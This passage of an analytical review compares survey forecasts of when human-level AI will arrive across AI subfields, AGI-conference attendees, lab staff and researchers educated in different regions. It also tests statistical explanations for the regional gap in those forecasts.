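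Forecasts with known outcomes would be a better test. One recent result has favoured people who expected fast progress. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete at a given success rate, in hours of human expert time. In LEAP's eighth wave, the median expert expected the longest tasks completed with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

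The result favours people who expected faster progress, wherever they worked. It would support the idea that labs have better information only if lab staff had expected faster progress than academics, but Murphy and colleagues found little difference between industry and the other groups. Superforecasters, who had no special access to the labs, expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

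LEAP could eventually separate the explanations, since the institute plans to run it for three years and some members will change jobs in that time. If private information shortens forecasts, people should predict earlier dates after joining a lab. If selection is responsible, their dates should already be early before they join. If current employment matters, through self-interest or colleagues' opinions, people should predict later dates after they leave. But the panel has only about 20 members at the leading companies, so it may not include enough job changes to give a clear answer.

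## Subfields and general-AI specialists

Researchers in robotics, machine learning and other established subfields have given similar dates for human-level AI, while researchers who aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) have given earlier ones. In 2018, attendees at a conference on human-level AI expected it in about half the time that attendees at two mainstream AI conferences did. Proportionally, that gap is smaller than the regional gap in 2016 but larger than the regional gap in 2019.

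### Robotics, machine learning and the rest of AI

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, compared robotics researchers with other AI researchers. The AI group was 200 authors from AAAI and IJCAI, the two broad AI conferences, and the robotics group was 101 authors from a leading robotics conference and Fellows of an engineering society for robotics. Walsh also polled 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. All three groups gave years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" under Müller and Bostrom's looser definition, which covers only most professions.

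| Group | People | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics researchers | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI researchers | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Readers of the article | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The four-year gap between the AI and robotics groups is too small to show a real difference. Walsh's respondents chose from a short list of years that went from 2050 to 2075 to 2100, and Walsh estimated each median by interpolating between the two nearest dates. If a quarter of the robotics group chose 2075, four people picking 2050 instead of 2100 would have moved that group's median from 2065 to 2061. The 90% years are even less reliable because they fall after 2100, where the only options were "after 2100" and "never".

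Respondents also judged which of 70 occupations machines could take over within two decades. Robotics researchers named 29.0 on average and AI researchers 31.1, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.096). The readers named 36.5, significantly more than either group. The survey could therefore detect a moderate difference, but it found none between robotics and AI researchers.

Grace and colleagues compared Walsh's dates with a date of 2057 from the machine-learning authors in their own 2016 survey. They concluded that their findings about HLMI would hold for experts outside machine learning, and called the difference tiny next to the regional gap. The 2057 date is the median answer of the respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years. Walsh asked the question the same way, so 2057 is a fairer comparison than 2061, the survey's overall 50% year.

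The definitions are a bigger problem for the comparison. Grace and colleagues describe Walsh's question as "almost identical" to theirs, but in their appendix they call their own definition more demanding. The machine-learning authors therefore gave a slightly earlier date for a harder target, either because they were somewhat more optimistic than Walsh's respondents or because respondents pay little attention to the exact definition. The 2019 survey supports the second explanation, since its looser definition barely changed the overall date. The gap is modest in any case, with median forecasts of about 40 years after the survey for machine learning, 44 for AI and 48 for robotics.

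### Authors at different venues in 2023

Grace and colleagues had a much larger sample in 2023, when they added AAAI, IJCAI, ICLR and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* to NeurIPS and ICML. They report that the 50% dates of the two sets of authors differed by 0.25 years for HLMI and 6.3 years for full automation of labor (FAOL).

Grace and colleagues don't state which group's date they subtracted from the other's, so the minus signs on both differences don't show which group gave the earlier dates. The results for other milestones don't resolve this, because 16 of the 38 differences they list are negative and 22 are positive. Whichever group expected HLMI sooner expected 22 other milestones later. Only three differences exceed seven months: FAOL, playing all Atari games (4.5 years) and telephone banking (1.3 years).

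It is also unclear which group the NeurIPS and ICML authors were compared with. In the appendix, Grace and colleagues describe a comparison with the four new venues, but in the main text they compare these authors with the full sample. The NeurIPS and ICML authors make up 58% of that sample, so including them shrinks any gap. If the published differences come from the full-sample comparison, the gap between these authors and everyone else would be about 2.4 times as large (1/0.42), or roughly 0.6 years for HLMI and 15 years for FAOL.

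Even the larger figures could easily be due to chance. If opinions varied as much as in 2016, a sample of 1,714 HLMI forecasts split 58 to 42 would be large enough to detect a gap of about 12%, or three years. The 774 FAOL forecasts would be enough to detect a gap of about 19%, or 18 years. For HLMI, this is good evidence that the two groups of authors agreed closely.

The comparison between original and added venues is weaker evidence about subfields, because ICLR and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* publish machine-learning research, just as NeurIPS and ICML do. The "new" group therefore contains many of the same kind of researcher. A further 529 people had published in both an original and an added venue. Comparing machine-learning authors with people who published only at AAAI or IJCAI would be better evidence about the rest of AI, but Grace and colleagues don't report that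 comparison. The published comparisons from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel don't provide it either, because they put all computer scientists in one group.

### Extrapolating from one's own area

In its surveys, AI Impacts also asked respondents about their own areas as an indirect way to forecast human-level AI. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and how many years they had spent in it. They then estimated how far the area had advanced since they started, as a fraction of the progress needed from that point for software to match people at the tasks the area studies.

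If someone has worked in an area for *t* years and it has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in that time, the whole distance takes *t*/*f* years at the same pace. The time left is

*t*/*f* − *t*.

For example, a researcher who has spent five years on speech recognition and thinks it has come 20% of the way would get 5/0.2 − 5 = 20 more years.

In 2023 the median extrapolation was 19 years, or about 2042. Grace and colleagues note that this is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for FAOL. The formula in their article omits the final subtraction of *t* and would give 25 years in the speech recognition example. If they calculated the results that way, the 19 years would count from when each person started, and the typical time left would be several years shorter. They treat the figure as time from the survey, so the omission is probably only in the write-up.

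The method assumes steady progress, but 60% of the 2023 respondents said their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half was faster. If the acceleration continues, the 19-year estimate is too long. It is also unclear how many areas must reach human level before HLMI exists. Some areas are defined by a method, such as reinforcement learning, and others by a result, such as speech recognition. A single successful method could automate every task while most other methods remained far from human level, and some necessary tasks may not belong to any existing area.

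Grace and colleagues published no breakdown by area for 2023. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) gives a partial one for 2016, based on 107 answers and excluding people who said their area had already reached human level. Respondents named 42 areas, too many to compare one by one, so AI Impacts separated people who named the whole field, such as "machine learning" or "deep learning", from those who named something narrower, such as robotics or natural language processing.

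| Respondents in 2016 | Median year in which their area would reach human level |
|---|---|
| All | 2056 |
| Named machine learning or deep learning as a whole | 2052 |
| Named a narrower area | 2064 |
| Under 10 years in the area | 2044 |
| At least 10 years in the area | 2106 |
| At least 20 years in the area (8 people) | 2162 |

People who named machine learning as a whole gave answers that implied a date for human-level performance 12 years earlier than people who named a narrower part of it. AI Impacts notes that one might expect the reverse, since the whole field could hardly reach human level before its parts did. But different people gave the two sets of answers, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. The group sizes are also uncertain, because AI Impacts gives them as 69 and 70, which add up to more than the 107 answers used.

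The gap between newcomers and veterans is much larger, at 62 years. Most of it could come from how the extrapolation works, so it may not conflict with the finding that seniority made no clear difference to direct forecasts of HLMI. Suppose an area covered 5% of the distance to human level in the fifteen years to 2011 and another 10% in the five years to 2016. Someone who had been there for all twenty years would report 15%, which extrapolates to 20/0.15 − 20, or 113 more years. Someone who arrived in 2011 would have seen 10 of the remaining 95 points covered, or 10.5%, which extrapolates to about 43 more years. Their dates would be 70 years apart even though they agree about what happened in the area.

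The same effect could create false differences between subfields. If people who called their area "deep learning" had mostly entered it recently, while people in older areas such as robotics had been there longer, the deep-learning dates would be earlier even if everyone had the same view of the future. AI Impacts did not split the answers by both area and experience, and 107 answers were hardly enough for that.

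The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed the method, got far later dates from it. In the 2012 Overcoming Bias post *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that AI had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human level in twenty years, which implies another 180 to 380 years. Hanson then informally asked about 15 experts in areas such as knowledge representation, analogical reasoning and robotic grasping. According to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), most also put their area's progress at under 10%. The median extrapolation from the full set of answers was 372 years from 2020.

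Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their area, and several of those areas were far from the machine learning that dominated the 2016 sample. The eight veterans in the 2016 survey, whose forecast was 142 years from 2020, were closer to Hanson's experts than the other respondents were, so experience explains part of the gap. The rest could reflect a real difference between older symbolic areas and machine learning, but with only 15 experts in Hanson's sample and eight veterans in the 2016 survey, it could also be chance.

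### General-AI specialists in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups with very different connections to general AI. The first had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom describe its members, most of whom did technical work, as committed to returning AI research to its original goal of general intelligence. The second had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Its members were mostly theorists and were often critical of claims that progress would be easy. The other two groups were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

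| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median 50% year | Mean 50% year | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 2073 | 90% |
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 2092 | 60% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 2097 | 55% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 2072 | 50% |

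The AGI group's median was eight to ten years earlier than those of the other three groups. The AGI group supplied 42% of the replies, so it strongly influenced the survey's best-known result, an overall median of 2040. The median of the other three groups combined must lie between 2048 and 2050.

The gap in medians between the AGI attendees and the most-cited authors nearly disappears in the means, which were 2073 and 2072. The median better represents a typical answer, but the means show that some AGI attendees expected human-level AI much later than the rest of their group. Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their answers in each, which makes the groups look more alike than they were.

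The AGI attendees differed from the other groups more about what would follow human-level AI than about when it would arrive. They gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level, while the other groups gave 50% to 60%. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24% on average, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors.

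Sceptics may have been less willing to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who gave a keynote at the philosophy conference, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom tested for this bias by pressing 28 people who had not replied, chosen at random from the philosophy group and the most-cited authors. Three then answered. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than their group's median and the one from the philosophy group gave a later date, but three answers are too few to show much in either direction.

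Walsh suspected that the AGI group had made Müller and Bostrom's overall date earlier, and designed the 2017 survey partly to see what other experts would say. Its dates of 2061 and 2065 are about 20 years later than the earlier survey's overall date of 2040, which used the same definition. But they are also 11 to 17 years later than the dates from Müller and Bostrom's other three groups, so AGI specialists explain only part of the difference. Müller and Bostrom's invitation mentioned a forthcoming book called *Superintelligence*, which may have attracted people who took the idea seriously, whatever their field.

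Walsh also describes a 2016 poll in which Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2040 and superintelligence some years later would also have chosen "more than 25 years", so the poll is weak evidence that eminent researchers reject early dates, though people have sometimes cited it as such. The answers are also too coarse to distinguish Etzioni's Fellows from Müller and Bostrom's AGI group.

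### Three conferences in 2018

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, made the most careful comparison between general-AI specialists and other researchers. In the summer of 2018 they approached randomly chosen people at ICML and IJCAI in Stockholm, and at a joint conference on human-level AI (HLAI) in Prague. The Prague event included the annual AGI conference, a conference on brain-inspired architectures and a workshop on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The survey received 164 complete responses, 119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague.

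They avoided terms such as AGI, which might have put some people off, and asked when AI could do a given share of human tasks at least as well as a typical person. Human tasks meant everything people are currently paid to do. Three scenarios involved many separate narrow systems that together cover 50%, 90% or 99% of tasks, and two involved a single broadly capable system that covers 90% or 99%. For each scenario, respondents gave the number of years until the chance of it happening reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

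The regression is like those of 2016 and 2019, but it holds job type, region of residence and gender fixed. The coefficient of −0.687 for HLAI attendance means that attendees' forecasts were half as long as those of comparable people in Stockholm.

| Scenario | Median 50% forecast, everyone | Coefficient for HLAI attendance | p-value | HLAI forecast as a multiple of the others' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
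| Narrow systems, 50% of tasks | 10 years | −0.378 | 0.061 | 0.69 |
| Narrow systems, 90% of tasks | 25 years | −0.676 | 0.002 | 0.51 |
| One broad system, 90% of tasks | 32.5 years | −0.687 | below 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Narrow systems, 99% of tasks | 50 years | −0.624 | 0.002 | 0.54 |
| One broad system, 99% of tasks | 50 years | −0.774 | below 0.001 | 0.46 |

The HLAI attendees gave earlier dates in all five scenarios. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the effect significant in all five, but in the easiest scenario it is significant only at the 10% threshold. The other four results are much stronger, and each would pass Holm's correction for the ten factors in its own regression, which the 2019 regional gap did not. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.2, so the 95% interval for the last row runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Because all five results come from the same 45 people, they amount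 to one strong finding.

HLAI attendees also had fewer years between their 10% and 90% dates, from which Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that they were less uncertain. But a person who halves the time until each date also halves the gap between the dates. For a broad system that does 99% of tasks, the coefficient on attendance was −0.758 for this gap and −0.774 for the 50% date, so attendees were about as uncertain as everyone else in proportion to their dates. For narrow systems that do 50% or 90% of tasks, their ranges were somewhat tighter even in proportion.

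Survey completion rates can help show whether enthusiasts were more likely to answer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report rates of 37.5% for ICML and IJCAI and 50.6% for HLAI, but their counts of 119 out of 286 and 45 out of 120 give 42% and 37.5%. If the counts are right, the general-AI specialists were slightly less likely to finish, unlike in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where they were the most likely to reply.

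Despite the twofold gap, conference, job, residence and gender together explained only 6% to 16% of the variation in the 50% forecasts. The team also had to leave out answers that amounted to "never", which 15 people gave for at least one scenario. If most of those people were in Stockholm, the true gap between the conferences is wider than the regression estimate.

In the regression, people who lived in Asia gave later dates than people who lived in North America in all five scenarios, though the team did not test that difference directly. The pattern by place of study was the reverse.

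### Public statements since 2000

A third comparison, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, uses public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each statement, AI Impacts recorded the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. For statements since 2000, the median was 2033 among AGI researchers, 2051 among other AI researchers, 2031 among futurists and 2101 among everyone else.

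The 18-year gap between AGI and other AI researchers is in the same direction as the survey results, but the evidence is weak. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the gap comes from 13 statements by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers. The statements span at least 12 years, so the two groups may have made theirs at different times. People who publish a predicted date are also likely to have a striking one, whereas surveys include some people who would never have volunteered a prediction.

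### Better knowledge or earlier optimism

The early forecasts of general-AI specialists, like those of staff at the leading AI companies, could come from better knowledge or from selection. These specialists spend their careers on how to combine abilities into one system, which a specialist in medical imaging, for example, may seldom think about. But they may have chosen that career because they already believed that general AI was close.

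Selection alone could produce a gap as large as the one found in 2018. Suppose all AI researchers have the same information, but a third expect human-level AI in 20 years, a third in 40 and a third in 80. The median is 40 years. Now suppose people in the 20-year group are four times as likely as those in the 80-year group to specialize in general AI, and people in the 40-year group are twice as likely. Then 4/7 of the specialists expect human-level AI in 20 years, 2/7 in 40 and 1/7 in 80. Their median is 20 years, half that of the whole field.

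AI Impacts argues that selection probably makes AI researchers too optimistic, and AGI researchers even more so. It reasons that the bias can be no larger than the gap between the groups' forecasts, which is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. It attributes most of the bias to the AGI group, because removing a few optimists from a large field barely changes the opinion of those who remain. This limit holds only if other researchers aren't too pessimistic for reasons of their own. If they are, the gap would be a poor measure of how far off the specialists were.

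AI Impacts acknowledge that expertise could also explain the gap. If specialists' knowledge of general systems were the cause, they should differ from other researchers mainly in their forecasts for a single broad system. But in the 2018 results, their forecasts for 90% of tasks were half as long as other researchers', both for a single broad system and for a collection of narrow ones. This looks more like general optimism about AI, though it is not decisive, because someone who expects a broad system soon would also expect it to do the work of the narrow ones.

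Müller and Bostrom's respondents also chose the research approaches they thought most likely to lead to human-level AI. The groups gave similar answers except on whole brain emulation, which means copying the structure of a brain in software. In the AGI group, 46% chose it, while none of the most-cited authors did. The progress of the following decade came mainly from neural networks and large datasets, which the AGI group did not choose significantly more often than the others. The AGI group's earlier dates therefore don't seem to have come from knowing which method would succeed.

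Lay opinion is another reason for caution about attributing early forecasts to specialist knowledge. The news readers Walsh surveyed gave a median of 2039, almost the same as the AGI specialists' 2040 under the same definition. However, these readers had chosen to read about AI beating poker players and then to take a survey, so they too were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most people.

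AGI specialists' past predictions have a mixed record. AI Impacts put the median date in their statements from before 2000 at 1988, compared with 2031 for other AI researchers. It warns that these early figures are noisy, but at least half of the AGI predictions had clearly failed. More recently, the wider field has moved towards what the specialists expected a decade earlier. In 2023 the conference authors gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, much closer to the AGI group's 2040 than to the 2061 of the 2016 survey, and for a stricter definition than the AGI group's. This makes the specialists look less eccentric, but it doesn't show that either date is right.

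Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected data that could provide a fairer test. They asked people at all three conferences for the chance that highly automated cars would be available by the end of 2019, and fully automated ones by the end of 2021. The team published its results before either date, so it could not score the answers. Instead it flagged the 41 people who had given any of these short-term events a chance of exactly 0% or 100%, reasoning that nobody without inside information should be certain. Adding this flag to the regression barely reduced the gap between the conferences, so careless certainty does not explain the specialists' early dates. Scoring the answers by conference would show whether the specialists were also too optimistic about cars, although two or three questions would be too few to show which group judges AI progress better.

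## Possible explanations of the regional gap

No survey set out to explain why researchers who studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who studied in North America, but the published figures allow at least a rough check of several explanations. Some treat the gap as a side effect of averaging or sampling, and others as a real difference in opinion.

### Averaging and firm sceptics

A few firm sceptics can move a group's 50% year a long way. Suppose 60% of a group share an exponential curve that reaches 50% after 30 years, and the other 40% think HLMI will practically never arrive. The group's average probability after *t* years is

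0.6 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/30)).

The group's average forecast reaches 50% when 2^(−*t*/30) falls to 1/6, so *t* = 30 × log₂ 6, or about 78 years, although the median member still says 30. A second group with the same majority opinion and no sceptics would reach 50% at 30 years. The two groups would be 48 years apart, slightly more than the real gap in 2016, even though most people in both gave the same forecast.

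Averaging alone does not explain the gap, which also appears in individual forecasts. Grace and colleagues' 2016 regression compared the year by which each respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance. North American forecasts were 2.9 times as long as those of comparable Asian graduates, while the ratio between the two group dates was 2.5.

A larger minority of sceptics in North America is still possible, because it would also shift the median of the individual answers. The median in the example stays at 30 only because everyone in the majority says exactly 30. If the majority's forecasts instead varied as much as the raw 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulated, and 40% of the group were sceptics, the median forecast would be later than those of 83% of the non-sceptics, at about 75 years. The robust regression does not rule out a minority of this size either.

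The 2023 results also fit this explanation. If every Asian graduate and 72% of everyone else shared a curve reaching 50% after 18 years, and the other 28% thought HLMI would practically never arrive, the curve for everyone else would reach 50% after 31 years. The estimates derived earlier from the published figures were 18 years for Asian graduates and 29 for everyone else. The curve for both groups combined would reach 22% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, and the actual curve reached 20%, 50% and 80% in those years. Real opinions are much more varied, so the match shows only that a difference in the share of sceptics could account for the whole gap, not that the model is right.

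The number of researchers in each region who think HLMI is impossible is unknown. It is hard to establish from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, partly because only respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing could write "never". Sceptics given the fixed-years framing had to enter very low percentages instead.

It would be better to ask researchers directly for the chance that the event never happens. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024 and asked whether AI systems will ever have experiences such as perceiving or feeling pain. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that they never will, but the mean was 29%. A quarter said 1% or less, and another quarter said 50% or more. Opinion on HLMI may be less divided, since the answer does not depend on theories of consciousness. Asking the same question about HLMI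 and splitting the answers by region would show whether the regions differ in their typical forecast or in their share of sceptics.

### Age, citations, gender and framing

The 2016 regression makes it very unlikely that the gap arose because Asian graduates were younger or less cited than North American ones. Its seniority coefficient was 0.097 for each standard deviation of seniority, which is roughly eight years. For seniority to produce a ratio of 2.9, North American respondents would have to be about 11 standard deviations, or nearly 90 years, more senior. Even at the top of the coefficient's 95% interval, they would have to be about 24 years more senior, but the average respondent had started a PhD less than nine years earlier.

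Gender could matter even less, because so few respondents were women. If one in ten Asian graduates and no North American graduates had been women, the Asian forecasts would be about 2.5% shorter based on the 2016 gender coefficient, and only 10% shorter based on the bottom of that coefficient's interval. The effect of question framing in 2016 was also too small to produce the gap.

The extra factors in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 model, such as employer and conference, did not account for the gap either, but neither team controlled for subfield within machine learning. The largest difference between kinds of AI researcher in these surveys is from 2018, when Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that attendees at a general-AI conference gave forecasts half as long as other researchers did. Even if every Asian graduate in 2016 and no North American one had been a general-AI specialist, this difference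 would have produced a regional ratio of only 2, well short of the actual 2.9. To produce the 2019 ratio of 1.6, the share of specialists would have had to differ between regions by about 70 percentage points. Subfield could therefore explain the gap only if some unmeasured difference between subfields is much larger than this one.

### Origin, education and residence

The surveys record where people took their first degree, but several explanations are about where they grew up or where they live. Zhang and colleagues report that the country of a person's first degree differs from their nationality in up to 20% of cases.

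If forecasts depend on where researchers grew up, misclassifying them by first degree makes the measured gap too small. Suppose a fifth of the people with North American degrees grew up in Asia and forecast like other Asians, while everyone with an Asian degree grew up there. The measured difference on the logarithmic scale would be only 80% of the true one. After correction, the 2016 ratio would rise from 2.9 to about 3.7, and the 2019 ratio from 1.6 to about 1.9. If forecasts depend on the education itself, the first degree is the right measure and no correction is needed. In either case, misclassification could have created the gap only if people with the earliest forecasts were more likely to be placed in the Asian group.

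Migration is a more serious complication. In the 2019 sample, 39% had studied in Asia and 12% worked there, so at least two thirds of those who had studied in Asia worked elsewhere. People who move to another continent for a career in machine learning may expect more from the field than classmates who stayed at home. North American graduates could join a leading laboratory without moving abroad, so their group would include more people with modest expectations.

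If migration selects optimists, Asian graduates who work abroad should give earlier forecasts than those who stayed. If the gap instead comes from attitudes common in Asia, those who stayed should give forecasts at least as early. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, people living in Asia gave later dates, which fits the migration explanation. But that difference was never tested, and people who travel from Asia to a conference in Stockholm or Prague may differ from other researchers in Asia.

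A regression that included both region of first degree and region of work would be a better test, but no survey team has published one. The survey by Dreksler and colleagues drew on the same list of conference authors as the 2023 survey, but the regressions they describe used age, gender, AI use, political views and religiosity, not region. To protect anonymity, they removed demographic and professional details from the researchers' answers before sharing the data, so nobody outside the team can make the comparison. The forecasts also concern subjective experience, so a regional difference in them would be only indirect evidence about HLMI.

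The effect of where researchers earned their doctorates is also untested. Many of the Asian graduates who moved abroad probably trained in the same departments as the North American graduates. If so, the gap persisted despite years of shared training, which would suggest it comes from earlier experience or from who chose to move.

### Who replies

In each survey, people who studied in Asia were slightly less likely than others to respond. Based on comparisons of respondents with non-respondents, their response rate was about 91% of the average in 2016 and 92% in 2019. Grace and colleagues put it at 84% of the average in 2023.

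As in 2016, this could distort the comparison only if willingness to reply depended on opinion, and did so differently in the two regions.

The 84% figure allows a rough estimate of the possible effect. If the entire 2023 shortfall came from the half of Asian graduates with the later forecasts, that half replied at 68% of the average rate and the other half at the full rate. With the spread that Adamczewski found in the 2023 answers, this would make the Asian forecasts look about 13% shorter than they were. Everyone else's forecasts would appear about 1.15 times as long as the Asian ones even if the two groups agreed. The estimated ratio in 2023 was 1.6, so most of the gap would remain.

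Researchers' opinions could also affect who replies without changing the overall response rate. For this to explain the whole 2023 gap, the half of Asian graduates with earlier forecasts would have to be about four times as likely to reply as the other half, with no such effect elsewhere. A factor of about two in each group would be enough if the effect ran in opposite directions, but there is no obvious reason why it would. In 2016, even if none of the half of Asian graduates with later forecasts had replied, the ratio would have been about 2.6, less than the 2.9 that the regression found.

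Readers of AI Impacts' announcement argued about how much researchers' opinions could affect whether they responded, though they were discussing opinions on AI risk, not dates. One would not draw conclusions from a 15% response rate, noting that some leading medical journals reject surveys with rates below 60%. Another thought it implausible that opinion could change response rates threefold, because the rates differed by at most about 1.5-fold between demographic groups and the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. This comparison isn't proof, since opinion could matter more than job or seniority, but a fourfold effect in only one region would be remarkable.

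The restrictions on payment to some countries in 2023 could also have affected who replied. Dreksler and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using a different payment service for people in China and Israel, although only 6.2% of the researchers they reached took part. They do not report response rates by country, so it is unclear whether the Chinese response rate rose as a result.

### Different readings of "every task"

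Some respondents might take "every task" in the definition of HLMI to mean the main tasks in ordinary jobs, while others might include the hardest tasks that any worker does. If Asian graduates more often read the phrase in the first way, they would give earlier dates without being more optimistic about AI. The gap should then shrink when a question defines the target more explicitly.

Two results suggest that the regional gap depends partly on how the question defines human-level AI. The ratio between North American and Asian forecasts was lower under the more concrete definition used in 2019, though that may be due to chance. In 2016, the ratio was also lower for full automation of labor (FAOL), which was defined in terms of occupations, than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). On a logarithmic scale, the gap for FAOL was roughly half as large.

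The questions about particular jobs that came before FAOL may have produced this effect by making people think about the same hard cases. Asian graduates' timelines lengthened proportionally more than North Americans' between the two questions, as we would expect if the Asian graduates had read "every task" more loosely. The same pattern would appear if the FAOL question moved everyone's answers towards dates about a century away.

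Respondents to the 2023 survey disagreed about which occupation would be automated last. Grace and colleagues sorted 91 of the answers under computing and mathematics, 77 under the sciences, 56 under healthcare, 49 under management, and 39 under arts, entertainment and media. Someone who expects nursing to be the last human job has different machines in mind from someone who expects it to be mathematics. Grace and colleagues did not split these answers by region, although that would be a simple way to check whether respondents in different regions were forecasting different things.

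Loose reading of the question's wording may have widened the gap in 2016, but it probably did not create it. A gap remained under the 2019 definition and for FAOL. In the 2016 job-by-job forecasts, the regions agreed about truck drivers but not about retail salespeople, although both jobs are easy to picture.

### Attitudes to AI

People may expect a technology sooner if they look forward to it. In international polls by Ipsos, people in China were among the most likely to say that AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks, and people in the United States were among the least likely. If researchers share the attitudes of the country where they grew up, those who studied in Asia should expect HLMI earlier and also view it more positively.

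In 2023 they were somewhat more positive. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume HLMI would exist and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. The table shows the median answers, which need not add up to 100%.

| Effect of HLMI | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America | Studied elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
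| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Enthusiasm alone does not predict that Asian graduates would be more hopeful about HLMI on one question and more worried about AI on another. On the second question, the median Asian graduate gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, while the North American and European medians were both 5%.

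Asian graduates may instead expect AI to be more powerful, which could make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. But then they should also have given a higher probability to "extremely bad" in the first question, and they gave 5%, like everyone else. The extinction result may also not be robust, because survey respondents tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a small shift in answers from 5% to 10% can double the median. Grace and colleagues also used three versions of the extinction question and do not state which version the regional medians describe.

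There is also little sign of a link between attitudes and dates among individuals. In the 2019 regression, Zhang and colleagues included each person's expected value for HLMI, scoring the five outcomes from +2 (extremely good) to −2 (extremely bad). The coefficient was −0.028 with a standard error of 0.123, so more positive people gave very slightly earlier dates. Scoring the 2023 medians in the same way gives 0.40 for Asian graduates and 0.20 for North Americans. Using the 2019 coefficient, that difference would make the North American forecasts less than 1% longer, and less than 10% longer even at the end of the confidence interval, compared with a regional ratio of 1.6 in that regression.

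This calculation covers only one attitude, the belief that HLMI will turn out well. People who grew up during rapid economic growth in China or India might expect fast technological change, whether or not they think it good. That expectation should have led to earlier forecasts for every job in 2016, yet the forecasts for truck drivers hardly differed. National polls are also a poor guide to the attitudes of these researchers, most of whom had left Asia and all of whom knew far more about AI than the public. Attitudes clearly differ between regions, but the evidence that they cause the difference in dates is weak.

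### Habits of probability judgement

The gap might also come from how people turn a vague expectation into a number. In a series of studies by the psychologist J. Frank Yates and colleagues, Chinese subjects tended to be more overconfident than Americans about their answers to general-knowledge questions, but Japanese subjects did not. An overconfident person might be 90% sure of a set of answers but get only 70% of them right.

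Overconfidence would not produce the regional pattern in HLMI forecasts. In the fixed-probabilities framing, an overconfident respondent would put the 10% and 90% dates too close together without changing the 50% date. In the fixed-years framing, overconfidence pushes probabilities towards 0% or 100%. The median answers in 2016 were 1%, 10% and 30% for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, all below 50%, so overconfidence would lower most people's answers. Overconfident respondents would then seem to expect HLMI later, not sooner.

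A general tendency to give higher probabilities to uncertain events would fit better. It could also explain why Asian graduates gave a higher chance of extinction when asked about it on its own, but not when they had to divide 100% between five outcomes. People's estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is presented. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked.

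But this tendency would have to be very strong to produce the gap in dates. Adding ten percentage points to each of the median 2016 answers gives 11%, 20% and 40%. The fitted curve would then reach 50% after a little over 50 years instead of about 60, a ratio of less than 1.2. The tendency should also have much less effect in the fixed-probabilities framing, because respondents there give years instead of probabilities. A regional gap of similar size in both framings would count strongly against this explanation. None of the survey teams has published that comparison, although the 2023 sample is large enough for it.

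The laboratory studies may not apply to these respondents, because the studies used general-knowledge questions with known answers, and nobody knows the date of HLMI. Machine-learning researchers also work with probabilities daily, so they may lack some of the habits psychologists find in students.

### Scepticism in China

Some evidence suggests that researchers in China are not especially optimistic. In the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, interviewees who knew the Chinese research community described widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China said that people on the social network Weibo did not think one was possible, and described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and more interested in making money than in transforming the world. Interviewees reported similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom, and a PhD student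 contrasted it with the attitude of Silicon Valley.

Field and colleagues call these international comparisons speculative because they had little data. The professor's remark about Weibo also describes public opinion, not the opinions of researchers who publish at NeurIPS.

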